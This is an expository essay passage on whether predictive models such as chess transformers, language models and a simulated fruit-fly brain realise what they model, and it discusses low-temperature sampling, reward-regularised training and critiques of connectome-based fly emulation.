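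Better training has since removed part of the apparent need for search. *Stop Regressing* (2024) kept the same set-up but changed how Stockfish's evaluations were turned into training targets, and tested the networks on 10,000 puzzles. The earlier 270-million-parameter network had beaten AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, when AlphaZero played without search. Training on the new targets closed the gap to AlphaZero when it ran 400 simulations per move.

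*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) aimed for playing strength rather than imitation of an engine. Its network recognises a *fortress*, a defensive position that the weaker side can hold indefinitely. In the paper's example, it evaluates the position as a draw and finds the only drawing move. Search has trouble with fortresses because looking a few moves further never reaches an end.

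*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a recent Leela network that its developers trained by self-play with search. In this method, a search guided by the network picks better moves than the network alone would, the network learns to predict those moves, and the improved network guides the next search. The two conversions thus alternate. The study says BT4 plays at grandmaster strength without search, and reports that in one of its tests BT4 won all five games against a human rated above 2100. This result is weak evidence of grandmaster strength, because a player rated 2300, well below a typical grandmaster, would also win all five games about a quarter of the time if none were drawn.

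### Models that outplay their sources

A predictor can sometimes surpass its source, although the networks that learned from Stockfish are weaker than Stockfish itself. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a transformer only on transcripts of human games and found that it could sometimes outperform every player in the data. They prove that *low-temperature sampling* can make this possible. Lowering the temperature means raising each predicted probability to a power greater than 1 and rescaling, which makes the most probable moves even more likely.

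Suppose that in some position the players choose the best move 40% of the time and each of six different mistakes 10% of the time. A model that imitates them exactly also plays the best move 40% of the time. If we square its probabilities and rescale them to sum to 1, the best move gets $0.16/(0.16+6\times0.01)\approx73\%$, and at a temperature near zero the model almost always plays it. If each player errs in different positions, the model can avoid nearly all of their individual errors, much as a majority vote would.

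If 45% of players fall into the same trap and 40% see the best move, a chess model run at a low temperature will fall into the trap every time. The model therefore plays better than the people it learned from only where their mistakes are spread across different moves. It isn't trained to win, and the improvement comes from what most players have in common, not from a new idea about chess.

### Language models

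A language model is first trained to predict text. Training adjusts its parameters to give a higher probability to the next word, or part of a word, in a set of documents. To write, the model draws a word from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

*Simulators* (2022), an essay published under the name Janus, compares such a model to the laws of physics. The laws have no goals, but some of the things they govern do. Likewise, a model can continue a story about a schemer or a saint, and the essay calls these characters *simulacra* to distinguish them from the model that runs them. A model trained only to predict could therefore produce characters with any goals and any level of skill up to the model's limit.

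Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, anyone can pick a word, run it through a cryptographic hash function, and write down the hash followed by the word. Predicting the word from the hash would require reversing the function, which is practically impossible. Similarly, scientists writing the results section of a paper only report what they saw, while a model predicting that section has to work out the results without seeing the experiment. Yudkowsky concluded that training on human text doesn't limit a model to human intelligence, and that a model shaped by this harder task probably won't think as people do.

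Both essays reject the idea that the model simply imitates a person, but they differ more on how they expect it to work internally. A simulator in Janus's sense runs a character forwards, whereas Yudkowsky's hash example shows that a good predictor must often reason backwards from the text to whatever produced it. Yudkowsky is right about how hard the task is, but his inference about the model is weaker, because a task can be arbitrarily hard without anything learning to do it, and no model reverses secure hashes. Jan Kulveit also objected in a comment that human brains partly work by predicting their sensory inputs. That task has no upper limit on difficulty either, so difficulty doesn't separate models from people.

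Developers usually train the model further on rewards, for example from people's ratings of its replies or from automatic checks of its answers. A common method maximises the average reward minus a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for moving away from the original predictor $\pi_0$. The best policy under this objective is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

where $y$ is the reply to the text $x$. This is the control-as-inference formula again, with the predictor as the starting distribution, as Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley pointed out in 2022. Suppose the predictor gives a careless reply with probability 80% and a careful one with 20%, and only the careful one earns a reward of 1. With $\lambda=1$, the careful reply rises to 40%, and with $\lambda=0.25$ it rises to 93%.

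After reward training, a language model's outputs are no longer forecasts of what a person would write. Reproducing a common human mistake improves the model's score before this training, but may lower its reward afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows a related change. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the original model gave its answers closely matched how often it was right, but the match was much worse after further training.

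"A predictor conditioned on success" remains a fair description of the model when the penalty is strong. As the penalty weakens, the policy depends increasingly on the reward, including any faults in how it is calculated, and describing the model in terms of that objective becomes more useful. This doesn't show that the model uses an objective to guide an internal search.

### A fruit fly in a simulated body

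We can test more strictly whether a running model is a realisation when it models an organism, because we can compare the model's parts with the organism's. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking to food, grooming itself and eating. According to Carboncopies, Eon's chief executive seemingly confirmed that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* contrasted the project with earlier ones that relied on machine learning instead of brain data.

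Eon Systems' own explanation, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more cautious and describes several parts that came from machine learning. The model starts from the *connectome*, a map of the connections between neurons. Each of about 140,000 simulated neurons adds up its inputs, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body to the brain and back.

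| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, about 50 million connections | measured in a real brain |
| Whether a connection excites or inhibits | inferred from the predicted neurotransmitter |
| How each neuron responds | a simplified equation |
| Visual system | a network fitted to a task, with measured wiring as a constraint |
| Shape of the body, with 87 joints | measured with an X-ray scan |
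| Leg movements in walking | controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| How strongly senses drive neurons, and neurons drive movement | set by hand |

The simulated brain controls the body through a handful of descending neurons, whereas a real fly has more than 1,000. Some of the simulated neurons set the turning and forward speed, and trained controllers determine how the legs move. Eon Systems compares this with predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals. The wiring does affect behaviour. Simulated dust on the antennae activates touch neurons, whose signals pass through the brain model to the neurons that start grooming. But the realistic walking comes from the controllers, so it isn't evidence that the brain model is right. The simulated vision barely affects the fly's behaviour, and the company calls it "somewhat 'decorative'". Hunger, learning and hormones are largely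 missing. Eon Systems warns against reading the result as proof that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* rejects the stronger claim that a fly has been uploaded, and Carboncopies calls for agreed definitions and measures of success. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) present an experimental criticism in *The digital sphinx*. They connected the 302-neuron connectome of a nematode worm to a model of a fly's body, sending readings from 148 sensors in the body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints, rewarding it for matching the movements of real flies. The simulated fly walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, so Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model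 can reproduce behaviour accurately without being faithful to the biology.

The sphinx's method differs from Eon's. Its trained network had to learn the whole conversion from neurons to leg forces, while Eon set its connections by hand and used existing controllers. As one of the paper's reviewers pointed out, Eon had published no paper or code, so there was no exact method to test. The sphinx does show that training can make a body walk with almost any brain model in the loop. This also affects Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues' model of the whole fly, which walks and flies with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. That isn't a flaw in a study of how the body moves, but we can't infer from the movement whether the controller resembles the fly's nervous system.

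Brunton and colleagues also claim that a randomly connected network would have done as well as the worm's. The reviewers asked them to run that comparison, because the claim is central and they hadn't tested it. Another reviewer suggested that the worm's circuits may have contributed something after all. Worms also move rhythmically, and walking depends largely on rhythm, so vision or navigation might have been harder to fake. The same reviewer asked how the researchers could have recognised the model as meaningless if they hadn't built it that way.

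Researchers can start by shuffling the connectome, so that the simulated neurons are connected at random. If the simulated fly behaves just as well, the measured wiring contributed nothing to the result. The model should also predict the results of experiments that weren't used to build it. For example, researchers can silence the same neuron in the simulation and in living flies, then compare how turning changes in each. If the changes agree for many neurons, including some whose role was unknown, the simulation shares part of the fly's causal organisation, and it would be a realisation of the fly with respect to the properties that depend on that organisation.
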